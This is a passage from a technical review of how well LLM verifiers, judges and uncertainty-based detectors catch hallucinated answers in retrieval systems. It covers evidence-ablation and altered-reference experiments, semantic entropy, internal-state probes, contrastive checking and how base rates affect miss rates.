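where a₀ is the accuracy with the full text and aᵣ is the share of claims that still receive their original correct label after r rounds. An ideal verifier would drop to zero after the first round, because it would answer "not enough information" once the evidence was gone.

The team used FEVER and three smaller datasets: SciFact (scientific claims and research abstracts), Climate-FEVER (climate claims and Wikipedia sentences) and Check-COVID. They left out claims already labeled "not enough information". The table gives the percentage of accuracy retained after the first and fourth rounds. The last row shows a version of Llama that the team trained with a method called REAL.

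| Verifier | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 → 32 | 52 → 7 | 63 → 27 | 55 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 → 22 | 37 → 1 | 25 → 3 | 34 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 → 5 | 26 → 0 | 20 → 0 | 31 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25 → 2 | 24 → 2 | 26 → 3 | 29 → 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with REAL | 1 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 7 → 0 |

Deng and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary language models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence is stronger than their figures support. Every model except the untrained Llama lost more than half of its accuracy on every dataset as soon as the cited sentences were removed. Some of the verdicts that stayed correct were also legitimate. On FEVER, the untrained verifiers cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so supporting text often remained after the first round of removal.

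The fourth round is more informative, because most of the overlooked evidence should be gone by then, while the models can still use their stored knowledge. On FEVER, Llama retained 32% of its accuracy and GPT-4o-mini retained 22%. On SciFact and Check-COVID, no model retained more than about 7%. Many FEVER claims concern well-known people and places, which may explain the difference.

These percentages combine "supported" and "refuted" verdicts, so they are not miss rates. If a verifier still labels a false claim "refuted" after the evidence is removed, it is using something other than the passage, but a detector built on it would still flag the claim. Only the "supported" verdicts that remain after the evidence is removed correspond to misses, and the published results don't report them separately.

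Pavlíček and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. They replaced all the relevant evidence for their 300 claims with passages written for other claims on related topics. Qwen 3.5 9B had reached a verdict on 203 claims with the right evidence, but reached one on only 43 with the replacement passages. For the 27B version, the number fell from 146 to 21. Only 33 of the 9B model's new verdicts and 17 of the 27B model's matched the same model's earlier verdict on the claim, which is about 16% and 12% of their original verdicts.

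Of the remaining verdicts, 63% of the smaller model's and 81% of the larger model's were correct, so they were not random. Stored knowledge could explain this, but so could the replacement passages, some of which happened to be relevant to the claims. The team therefore does not treat every such verdict as an error.

Requiring a quotation did not prevent unsupported verdicts. In one procedure, two calls to the 9B model proposed quotations and a third call checked them. For the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals, the procedure quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365 and returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine but irrelevant to the claim. Both single judges correctly left the claim undecided.

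### Looking inside the verifier

Deng and colleagues also looked for stored knowledge in the verifier's internal activity. They compared evidence-based checking, in which the model must judge a claim by the sentences it is given, with knowledge-based checking, in which it receives only the claim and must use general knowledge. For each task, they selected the most active neurons that together accounted for 90% of the total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. This suggests that the tasks share much of their processing, as expected when both involve reading a claim and choosing a verdict, but it doesn't show which neurons determined the verdict.

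The second comparison uses the hidden state, the list of numbers in the model's last layer just before it starts to write its output. Let h₀ be the state with the full text, hᵣ the state after r rounds of removal, and h_K the state in knowledge-based checking. The measure is

alignment = cos(hᵣ − h₀, h_K − h₀).

A high value means that removing evidence moves the model's state toward knowledge-based checking. On SciFact, the average rose from 0.427 to 0.456 for the untrained Llama but stayed near 0.430 for the version trained with REAL. On FEVER and Check-COVID, the two versions' confidence intervals no longer overlapped by the second round.

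The result was weaker on Climate-FEVER. Both versions were closer to knowledge-based checking there, and their confidence intervals overlapped, although the trained version had a lower average. Deng and colleagues suggest the result was weaker because the dataset provides isolated sentences from several sources instead of one coherent document.

The rising alignment fits the idea that the model falls back on stored knowledge, but some of the rise would probably occur anyway. The knowledge-based prompt contains no evidence, so each deletion makes the other prompt more similar to it. The trained version's line may be flat simply because REAL trains the verifier to cite nothing when it abstains. If nothing is cited, nothing is deleted, so the next round presents the same text and produces the same hidden state.

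### REAL: training with missing evidence

REAL stands for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning. It presents each training claim twice. The first version includes the full text, and the verifier must return the correct label and evidence. In the second, the supporting or refuting sentences are missing, and it must return "not enough information" and cite nothing. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

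−log P(correct label and evidence | claim, full text) − log P(not enough information, no evidence | claim, reduced text).

The sum is small only if the verifier gives a high probability to the right output in both cases.

The method depends on removing all the relevant sentences. If one remains, training penalizes the verifier for using valid evidence. FEVER's annotators often marked only enough sentences to justify the label, so Deng and colleagues had three language models look for more and added those that a majority selected.

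They trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone, and it then responded to missing evidence on all four datasets, as the last row of the earlier table shows. They also report that it was more accurate than the original Llama on every dataset, but most of that gain comes from fine-tuning in general. The next table gives accuracy with the full text, in per cent, and adds a version trained on the same expanded evidence but without the examples that have sentences missing.

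| Llama-3.1-8B | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.1 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| Trained without missing-evidence examples | 96.1 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 91.1 |
| Trained with REAL | 95.7 | 89.4 | 74.9 | 88.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, adding the missing-evidence examples lowered scores by less than half a point on FEVER, about 2 points on SciFact and Check-COVID, and 10 points on Climate-FEVER. This is probably because REAL makes the verifier abstain more often when the evidence is fragmentary. The test set has no claims labelled "not enough information", so every abstention counts as an error. If a detector flagged abstentions, each abstention on a supported claim would be a false alarm.

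The version trained without these examples retained 89% of its FEVER accuracy after the first removal, far more than the original model. It may have learned never to answer "not enough information", because that was never the right answer in its training. Its higher retention therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it used more stored knowledge.

### Slanted searches and stable verdicts

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. They first had Llama 3.1 8B judge the claims from stored knowledge alone. It answered "not enough evidence" for 235 claims (47%) and reached a verdict on the other 265: 133 refuted, 99 supported and 33 with conflicting evidence.

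The paper doesn't report how many of these verdicts were right, but it compares them with those of a system that searched a collection of documents. The system's verdicts matched 81% of the "refuted" ones, but the published percentages imply that they matched only 38 of the 99 "supported" ones. So when this small model judged a claim true from memory, that verdict was a poor predictor of the one it would reach with documents.

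The system normally has Llama write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then looks for documents that resemble it. In the second experiment, Bakke and Heggelund slanted the search by having Llama write articles that supported the claim, opposed it or discussed it neutrally. Of all the documents found by any two of these versions, only 42% to 56% were found by both. Yet the share of each verdict hardly changed. The supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points, and the other two versions changed no verdict's share by more than 0.8 points.

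The verifier may have ignored the documents and followed its stored knowledge, but there are other explanations. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the different documents may have conveyed much the same information, or that the verifier concentrated on a few key passages. They slanted only the search, and every version drew on the same collection. The slant in favour of the claims was also incomplete, because Llama refused to write some of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims.

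Stable totals can also hide changes in individual verdicts. If 20 claims moved from "supported" to "refuted" and 20 others moved the opposite way, the totals would stay the same. In the paper, the verdict on one claim, about a politician's alleged link to hospice fraud, was "refuted" with the neutral and opposing articles, "conflicting evidence" with the supporting ones, and "not enough evidence" with the original system.

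The first experiment suggests that the documents affected the system's verdicts. The system answered "not enough evidence" for 12 claims with the documents and 235 without them, and its verdicts in the two set-ups agreed on 31% of all claims. The set-ups also used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. To find out whether stored knowledge decided a particular verdict, a tester would have to remove or alter the evidence for that claim.

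### Altering the passage

An altered-passage test is the counterpart to ablation. The tester changes the passage to contradict common knowledge, then has the verifier check a claim that repeats the familiar fact. A verifier that relies on the passage will reject the claim, while one that relies on stored knowledge will accept it. The claim is in the same position as answer B.

Schuster and colleagues built an early test of this kind. They took pairs of claims and evidence from FEVER and wrote a contrary version of each pair. For example, they added a claim and a passage that both call the English actor Tim Roth American. Combining the old and new sentences gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so the claim alone doesn't reveal the label. Three classifiers that read the evidence scored between 81% and 86% on ordinary FEVER pairs but only 56% to 59% on the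 new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Neither cues in the claim's wording nor world knowledge helps on this test, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 language models as judges that compare an answer with a short reference answer, which is simpler than checking it against a passage. For a question about what Iceland is made up of, the original reference is "volcanoes" and the altered one is "glaciers". Judges are supposed to grade by the reference provided, so with the altered reference they should reject "volcanoes" and accept "glaciers". The team kept only alterations that all 13 models judged to be wrong.

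The table gives error rates for five of the judges on 1,000 questions from SciQ, a larger collection of science questions, with plausible alterations like this one.

| Judge | Accepts familiar answer against altered reference | Accepts altered answer against original reference | Rejects altered answer that matches its reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 1.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 5.8% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
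| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.5% | 16.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.2% | 30.6% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | 53.5% | 1.1% |

The first column of figures shows how often each judge makes misses like the one in answer B. The second shows how often it accepts a mismatched answer that its stored knowledge doesn't support. The first rate is higher for all five judges, by 4 to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made this error but often rejected answers that matched the altered reference, so for it the conflict mostly caused false alarms.

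Further results suggest that stored knowledge is the cause. A judge's accuracy was nearly the same with the altered reference as with the original when the altered one matched the judge's stored knowledge. Judges also did worse on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. If the same holds for passages, a judge would have more difficulty disregarding the long-established 4 g limit than a figure that changes every month.

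GPT-5 was much less affected. On the same SciQ questions with altered references, its accuracy was 98.1% across equal numbers of familiar and altered answers, so it can have accepted at most 3.8% of the familiar ones. *Task Matters* (2025) nevertheless warns that stronger models may be no safer as judges, because GPT-5.2 did especially badly on tasks that call for stored knowledge when the supplied text contradicted that knowledge. But this drop suggests that GPT-5.2 relied on the text too much, whereas a judge that passes answer B relies too much on stored knowledge.

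### Prompts that allow or forbid outside knowledge

Some judge prompts make this mistake more likely. The *HalluScan* prompt lets the judge use "general knowledge", which makes sense for questions without a passage. When there is a passage, though, the judge can approve answer D without breaking its instructions. The prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) allows an answer to go beyond the context if the task "does not require grounding". A judge might treat a question about paracetamol as general medical knowledge and apply this looser rule, even though the hospital wanted answers from its own documents.

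Other prompts forbid outside knowledge. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) counts facts as hallucinated if they are "only true based on external knowledge". *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tells three small models to use only the supplied evidence and to pay close attention to numbers, units and conditions. It uses the same prompt for all three, so its results don't show how much the instruction helps.

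Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such an instruction, using GPT-4o. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when an altered reference replaces the original. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google. Random alterations replace the right answer with one from another question, so the result is often absurd.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, plausible | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, plausible | SciQ, random |
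|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.0 | 37.3 | 22.0 | 48.7 |
| Use only the reference | 11.2 | 22.5 | 20.2 | 34.1 |
| Reason step by step | 8.1 | 40.3 | 17.8 | 66.2 |

The instruction helped considerably with absurd references but reduced the drop by less than 2 points with plausible ones, which are closer to a real update such as Halden's. Step-by-step reasoning helped more with plausible references but made results worse with absurd ones on these two datasets. In one case, the altered reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the reference was wrong and rejected an answer that matched it. Most of GPT-4o's errors were false alarms of this kind, so the table provides less evidence about misses.

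Deng and colleagues' published prompt for evidence-based checking also tells the model to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence". Llama still kept more than half of its accuracy after the first removal. The instruction's effect is unknown without a run that omits it, but it clearly did not make every verdict depend on the cited sentences.

### When stored knowledge helps

A verifier checking whether a public claim is true should use everything it has learned, because ignoring relevant knowledge only makes the answer worse. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on small samples from two datasets, using the same prompt with three kinds of evidence.

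| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Documents from a keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The datasets' own evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Stored knowledge alone did almost as well as good evidence, falling short by four claims on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck. Poor evidence was much worse than none. But the AVeriTeC claims come from published fact-checks, which Claude may have read in training, and stored knowledge is less useful for unfamiliar material. The judges that Kumar and colleagues tested without documents did little better than guessing, and Halden's new limit could not have been in any model's training data before the hospital announced it.

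The low score with searched documents may include verdicts that are correct for a detector. If the documents don't settle a claim, "not enough evidence" is the right verdict about support, but it counts as an error on a benchmark that tests whether the claim is true. If Claude had relied on stored knowledge whenever the documents were unhelpful, its accuracy would have stayed near 81%. It evidently gave the documents a lot of weight, even when that led it away from a correct answer.

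Giving documents that much weight also has risks. A judge that considers only the passage will approve an answer copied from a false web page. Stored knowledge can help the judge notice that the page is wrong. *Task Matters* adds that a model that follows its context blindly may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document.

At Halden, a judge that used general medical knowledge to correct the notice would flag the current 3 g limit and approve the old 4 g one. A system that needs both checks could ask for separate verdicts on whether the passage supports the claim and whether the claim is true, and send disagreements to a person. Answer D would then count as true but unsupported, and staff could decide whether to keep the explanation about the liver.

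## Confidence and self-consistency: when the answering model is sure and wrong

Most of the detectors described so far compare an answer with a text. Another family measures the confidence of the model that wrote the answer, assuming that a model is less confident when it is wrong. "Confident" here means only that the model gives an answer a high probability, repeats it when asked again, or reports high confidence. These detectors need no text for comparison and can catch errors that come from guessing, but they miss errors the model makes confidently.

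### From token probability to semantic entropy

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer s with tokens t₁ to tₙ, given the prompt x, is the product

p(s | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | t₁, x) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, x).

The simplest detector flags answers with a low probability, but longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this effect. Differences in wording are harder to correct for. A model may divide its probability among "3 g", "three grams" and "3,000 mg", so each answer looks uncertain even though all three give the same dose.

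Sampling checks ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, so all three wordings of the 3 g dose count as one. Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, gives the formula as

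SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where p(C) is the probability of group C and the sum runs over all the groups. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. Suppose that the hospital's system answers the question about Halden's paracetamol limit ten times.

| Ten samples | Calculation (natural logarithms) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 g every time | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| 4 g nine times, 3 g once | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
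| 4 g five times, 3 g five times | −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Ten different doses | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

The first row is answer B repeated ten times. It gets the lowest possible risk score, 0, so no useful threshold would catch it. More samples would not help, since a thousand identical answers also score 0. The second row would still score 0.33 if the two doses were swapped, because the formula measures how spread out the answers are, not which one is right.

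Drawing ten samples also requires ten generations and up to 45 comparisons between pairs of answers. According to Wang, semantic entropy probes cut this computation by about two orders of magnitude but lose about 10% of the precision. To build a probe, researchers calculate the true entropy for many questions, label each value high or low, and train a classifier to predict the label from the model's hidden states in a single pass. But the probe learns to predict entropy rather than whether an answer is true, so if the model consistently gives the same false answer, the low entropy causes that answer to be labeled safe in the training data.

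### The wrong film director

Some systems use uncertainty to decide when a model should pause and search. DRAGIN, for example, combines the entropy of the next-token probabilities with measures of attention and meaning. Min and colleagues, who developed QuCo-RAG as an alternative, show DRAGIN failing on a question about a film. The model named the wrong director, Mario Camerini. DRAGIN measured low uncertainty for that name but high uncertainty for "II", a token the model only had to copy from the question.

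A wrong name that passes such a check can also spoil a later search. One system in the comparison uses the last generated sentence as its search query, including any false name in it. QuCo-RAG searches only for the head entity and the relation. For a claim about who directed a film, the query would contain the film's title and "directed by", but not the doubtful name.

On HotpotQA, DRAGIN gave exactly correct answers to between 17.5% and 19.5% of questions with three sizes of OLMo-2. A system that searched once at the start reached about 30%. ETC, which tracks changes in entropy from token to token, reached between 25% and 31%, so not every entropy-based system did as badly. These systems also differ in how they write their queries, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the uncertainty signal.

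Min and colleagues attribute the problem to poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. They add that training after pretraining often makes calibration worse because it encourages decisive answers.

### Errors that survive rephrasing

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* sorts wrong answers by what happens when someone asks the question differently. The study asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other short factual questions without giving them a passage to read. It varied each question with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five randomness settings, then divided the questions the model had first answered wrongly into three groups.

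- **Recoverable errors:** at least one variation produces the right answer.
- **Persistent errors:** every variation produces a wrong answer, and none produces an expression of uncertainty.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variation produces the right answer, but at least one produces "I don't know" or something similar.

The study calls persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for almost the opposite, errors that may change when someone asks again. The two groups can still overlap. For example, a model that names a different wrong person each time makes a persistent error that semantic entropy could catch.

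The study labelled the questions twice, the second time with an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". It then tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, seven of which detect errors through some form of uncertainty. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation across those seven methods.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the invitation** | | | |
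| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Average risk score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Miss rate | 34.2% ± 25.6 | 35.6% ± 24.7 | 22.9% ± 21.4 |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average risk score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Miss rate | 50.4% ± 33.5 | 35.9% ± 24.9 | 30.8% ± 23.0 |

The detectors missed half of the errors that persisted after the invitation, and they gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Some methods missed far fewer than half and others far more, a spread of 33.5 points that may come partly from different thresholds.

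The 50.4% miss rate applies to only 4% of the errors. Weighting the miss rates by the shares in the table gives an overall miss rate of about 35%, with or without the invitation. Persistent errors account for about 2 of those 35 points and recoverable errors for about 23. For the median question with a recoverable error, only 13% of the paraphrases produced a correct answer from Llama and 17% from Gemma, so "recoverable" doesn't mean that the model usually gets the answer right.

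The study treats a high detector score for expressed uncertainty as a failure, because a model that admits ignorance is not hallucinating. That is reasonable when the reply says "I don't know", but the study labels questions rather than replies, and a question gets this label if the model expresses uncertainty even once, under any variation. The detectors received only the original question. Most of the questions that moved into this group after the invitation had previously produced wrong answers with no sign of doubt, so many of the high scores probably went to false statements that a reader would want flagged.

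Results also differed by the source of a method's uncertainty estimate. Methods that use uncertainty expressed in the output were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based groups, methods that use internal states were best at finding persistent errors, and they found these more often than recoverable ones. The study shows these results in graphs without giving exact rates. The groups are small and overlap, with four methods using internal states, two using expressed uncertainty, and one method counted in both groups.

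### Wrong answers about facts the model can state

A model can be confident and wrong even when it has learned the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then made harmless changes to the prompt to produce errors.

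To check that the model knew the answers, the researchers used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already stores the answer. It reduced errors by up to 22% on questions the model had answered correctly before, and by less than 8% on questions it had consistently failed. The model was highly certain of some wrong answers despite knowing the right ones, and these errors recurred across prompts more consistently than other errors. Several methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but did disproportionately badly on these high-certainty errors.

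Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a larger test called Scientist QA. Each of its 2,925 questions names two similar scientists, gives a description that broadly fits both, and adds one fact that rules out one of them. One question is about Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Its description mentions a lectureship and membership of the Royal Society, then adds that this person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. Two separate questions ask whether Einstein won that prize and whether Witten did, to test whether the model can state the deciding facts.

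The table gives results for four commercial models at their higher reasoning settings, without web search.

| Model | Wrong answers | Share of these with both facts stated correctly | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 36% | 88% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 45% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 80% | 99% | 93% |
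| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 53% | 91% | 81% |

In at least a third of each model's errors, the model could state both facts but chose the wrong scientist. Gemini's low error rate may be misleading because Gemini also helped write the questions.

The last two columns show each model's reported confidence. All four models were less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to give a reliable warning. GPT-5.2's wrong answers averaged 81% confidence, so a detector that flagged only answers below 50% would miss at least 62% of them. DeepSeek without reasoning gave wrong answers 37% of the time, and its average confidence was 85% whether it was right or wrong.

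Hu and colleagues then tested eight detectors on answers from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives each detector's AUROC on all usable questions and on the questions where the model could state both facts.

| Signal | Detector | All questions | Both facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| | SeSE | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 |
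| Internal states | ICR Probe | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| | Mid-layer linear probe | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Outside evidence | MiniCheck, one-sided | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| | MiniCheck, contrastive | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The three sampling methods did little better than guessing. Each question offers only two names, and semantic entropy is the same whether a model picks the wrong name nine times out of ten or the right one nine times out of ten. The internal-state detectors did somewhat better. Two of them are ordinary probes, and ICR Probe tracks how the model's activations change from layer to layer.

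### Contrastive checking

The last two rows use MiniCheck, a small model that estimates how well a document supports a claim. The one-sided version scores only the answer that the model gave. The contrastive version also scores the alternative and subtracts:

risk = support for the alternative − support for the given answer.

Suppose MiniCheck gave answer B, with its 4 g limit, a support score of 0.6 because that figure appears in the Halden passage. A one-sided check with a threshold of 0.5 would accept it. If the same claim with 3 g scored 0.9, the contrastive risk would be +0.3, and a detector that flags any positive value would catch the error. The comparison works even when a checker's scores are too high, provided that both answers' scores are inflated equally.

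The AUROC of 0.987 can't be compared fairly with the other rows, as Hu and colleagues point out. MiniCheck received full profiles of the scientists after the model had answered, while the sampling and internal-state methods had no outside evidence. The contrastive version also received the only possible alternative answer. One of the two scientists is always the correct answer, so it only had to pick the name that fitted the profiles better.

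Anyone with such profiles could also give them to the answering model before it answers. When the team did this with the commercial models, the highest error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors.

In ordinary use, someone has to supply the alternative answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write alternatives for DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Contrastive checking then reached an AUROC of only 0.526 on DROP and 0.506 on GSM8K, compared with 0.604 and 0.558 for one-sided checking. These tasks also differ from Scientist QA in other ways, so poor alternatives may not be the only cause of the low scores. In a system like Halden's, a detector could test each dose in the passage as an alternative.

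### Matching the detector to the error

Tong and colleagues propose that detectors rank differently on different tests because each test contains a different mixture of errors. They distinguish four types.

| Type of error | What happens | Best signal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has no clear preference for the right answer | Disagreement among samples, internal states, or outside evidence |
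| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false and repeats it | Outside evidence |
| Distraction | The model could give the right answer, but other words in the prompt lead to a wrong one | The effect of removing those words |
| Unstable reasoning | Several answers or lines of reasoning are about equally likely | Disagreement among samples, or internal states |

Answer B is closest to distraction. The passage gives the current dose, but the old dose beside it, or the strong general association between paracetamol and 4 g, leads the model to the wrong figure.

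Their own detector targets errors caused by distraction. In one example, a prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, and asks the model to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The team suspects that the record label is more strongly associated with Clapton in the training data.

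The detector neutralizes two words of the prompt at a time and measures how far each change shifts the model's preference between its answer and the alternative. It then deletes the pair of words with the largest effect and repeats the measurements. If the original answer was wrong, deleting the misleading words should let the right answer emerge, but if the original answer was right, the deletion should mostly leave the model undecided. A classifier learns to tell these patterns apart.

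A separate experiment on 91 wrong answers supports this explanation. Neutralizing a phrase that favoured the wrong scientist raised the frequency of the right answer from 38% to 52%, while neutralizing one that favoured the right scientist lowered it to 15%. As a control for the first change, neutralizing a random phrase of the same length left the figure at 38%.

On the Scientist QA questions where Llama could state both facts, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.910, far higher than the sampling methods did. However, it receives the alternative answer, which those methods do not. In a matched test without the alternative, its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.902 to 0.866. The detector also needs access to the model's internals and took about 2.7 seconds per question on one data-centre GPU, or 1.7 seconds with a faster way of choosing which words to test.

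The results only partly fit the four types. On GSM8K, where the team attributes 41% of errors to missing knowledge or unstable reasoning, SelfCheckGPT (0.790) and the mid-layer probe (0.806) beat the word-removal detector (0.747), as expected under the scheme. Yet semantic entropy, which also measures disagreement among samples, scored 0.503. On TriviaQA, the team attributes only 11% of errors to distraction and 48% to wrong knowledge, which should favour detectors that use outside evidence. But the word-removal detector scored 0.949 there, compared with 0.823 for contrastive checking.

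The labels are also assigned afterwards, partly from repeated answers to the same question. An operator who sees only one answer doesn't know which type of error it might contain, so the scheme is more useful for choosing a combination of detectors than for choosing a detector for each answer. On GSM8K, adding other signals to the word-removal detector raised its AUROC to 0.821.

### Probes that learn the people in the test

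A single AUROC can hide how much an internal-state probe depends on having seen the same people in training. Scientist QA contains several questions about the same person. Tong and colleagues' mid-layer probe reached 0.904 when they divided the questions at random, but only 0.730 when they kept each person's questions together, so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. The probe had probably learned regularities about particular scientists. The word-removal detector gained less than 0.01 from the random split.

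They then trained the detectors on questions about scientists and tested them, without adjustment, on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The three internal-state detectors scored 0.677, 0.606 and 0.471, the last of which is slightly worse than guessing. Word removal scored 0.931. A hospital that trained a probe on questions about drugs would therefore need to retest it before using it on questions about staff or appointments.

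These results make the good performance of internal-state methods in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* less reassuring. That study found them the best uncertainty signal for persistent errors on two sets of general-knowledge questions, which differ from a hospital's documents. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from questions asked without a passage. In a retrieval system, the model's confidence depends on both the passage and its stored knowledge, and a single confidence score doesn't separate the two.

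### ReDeEP: passage or stored knowledge?

ReDeEP, a detector built for retrieval systems, tries to separate them. In each layer of a language model, attention heads bring in information from earlier text, including the passage. Feed-forward networks, which process each token's hidden state separately, hold much of the stored knowledge. ReDeEP assumes that hallucinations arise when the attention heads contribute too little and the feed-forward networks too much. Wang describes how it calculates a score for each new token.

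1. **Use of the passage.** For a given attention head, ReDeEP finds the context tokens that receive the most attention and averages their hidden states. The score E is the cosine between this average and the hidden state of the new token.
2. **Use of stored knowledge.** ReDeEP converts the hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary, once before the feed-forward network and once after it. The score P measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.
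3. **Combination.** A regression fitted to labelled examples gives the weights α and β in

   risk = Σ αP − Σ βE,

   where the sums run over the layers and attention heads that matter most. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

This design suits answer D. The reason about liver damage comes from stored knowledge, so P should be high and E low. Answer C is harder because the model can copy both doctors' names from the passage and still attach them to the wrong actions. High attention to the passage would make the false answer look well grounded. The same could happen with answer B if the model copied "4 g" from the phrase about the old limit. ReDeEP measures where a token seems to come from, but neither score tests whether the finished sentence agrees with the passage.

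Wang credits ReDeEP with the best results of its time at predicting hallucinations in retrieval systems, but also reports that such token-based methods can be inconsistent, sometimes giving two answers with the same meaning scores that differ by more than 50%. In one example, a model says that the first volume of *Captain America* appeared in March 1941. With retrieval, it adds that this was nine months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Wang treats the addition as harmless wording that distorts the detector's score. Under *RAGTruth*'s rule, though, the addition would be a hallucination if the retrieved text didn't support it, so some of the inconsistency may be justified.

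*SEReDeEP*, Wang's revision, keeps the two-part design but calculates both scores from semantic entropy, which probes estimate at each layer. For example, the stored-knowledge score becomes the change in estimated entropy across the feed-forward network. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than the original's. The revision should depend less on wording, but it still doesn't compare the claim with the passage. LUMINA, a 2026 detector that Hu and colleagues cite, also measures how much a model uses the retrieved text and how much it uses its own internal knowledge.

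A more direct test applies evidence ablation to the answering model instead of the verifier. Tong and colleagues describe GASP, another 2026 method, which removes retrieved text and recalculates the probability of the same answer. It could expose answer B if the 4 g came from stored knowledge, because the model would still give that dose a high probability without the notice. It would probably pass answer C, because the model would be very unlikely to mention Dr Reyes or Dr Lindqvist without the notice. The answer's probability would fall sharply, so the false answer would appear to depend on the notice.

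## How misses are counted, and how benchmarks hide them

A detector can have a good published score and still miss many false answers. A single score may not show the threshold used, the kind of error or the model that made the error. Benchmarks can also mislead when their labels are wrong or their false answers are unusually easy to catch.

### One detector, two workloads

Sinha's LLM judge caught 67% of false answers on HaluEval and flagged 7% of sound ones. Suppose, only as an illustration, that a detector with these rates checks 1,000 answers and the system withholds every answer the detector flags.

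| | 50 of 1,000 answers are false | 300 of 1,000 answers are false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers missed | 16.5 | 99 |
| Sound answers accepted | 883.5 | 651 |
| All answers accepted | 900 | 750 |
| False share of accepted answers | 1.8% | 13.2% |
| Accuracy of the detector | 91.7% | 85.2% |

With b for the share of answers that are false, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, the false share of accepted answers is

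b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

The detector misses a third of the false answers in both columns, but an accepted answer is about seven times as likely to be false in the second column. A hospital therefore can't work out from recall alone how many false answers its staff will read.

Accuracy is even less informative, because when most answers are sound, it mainly measures how often the detector accepts sound answers. In the first column, a program that accepted every answer would be right 95% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the detector.

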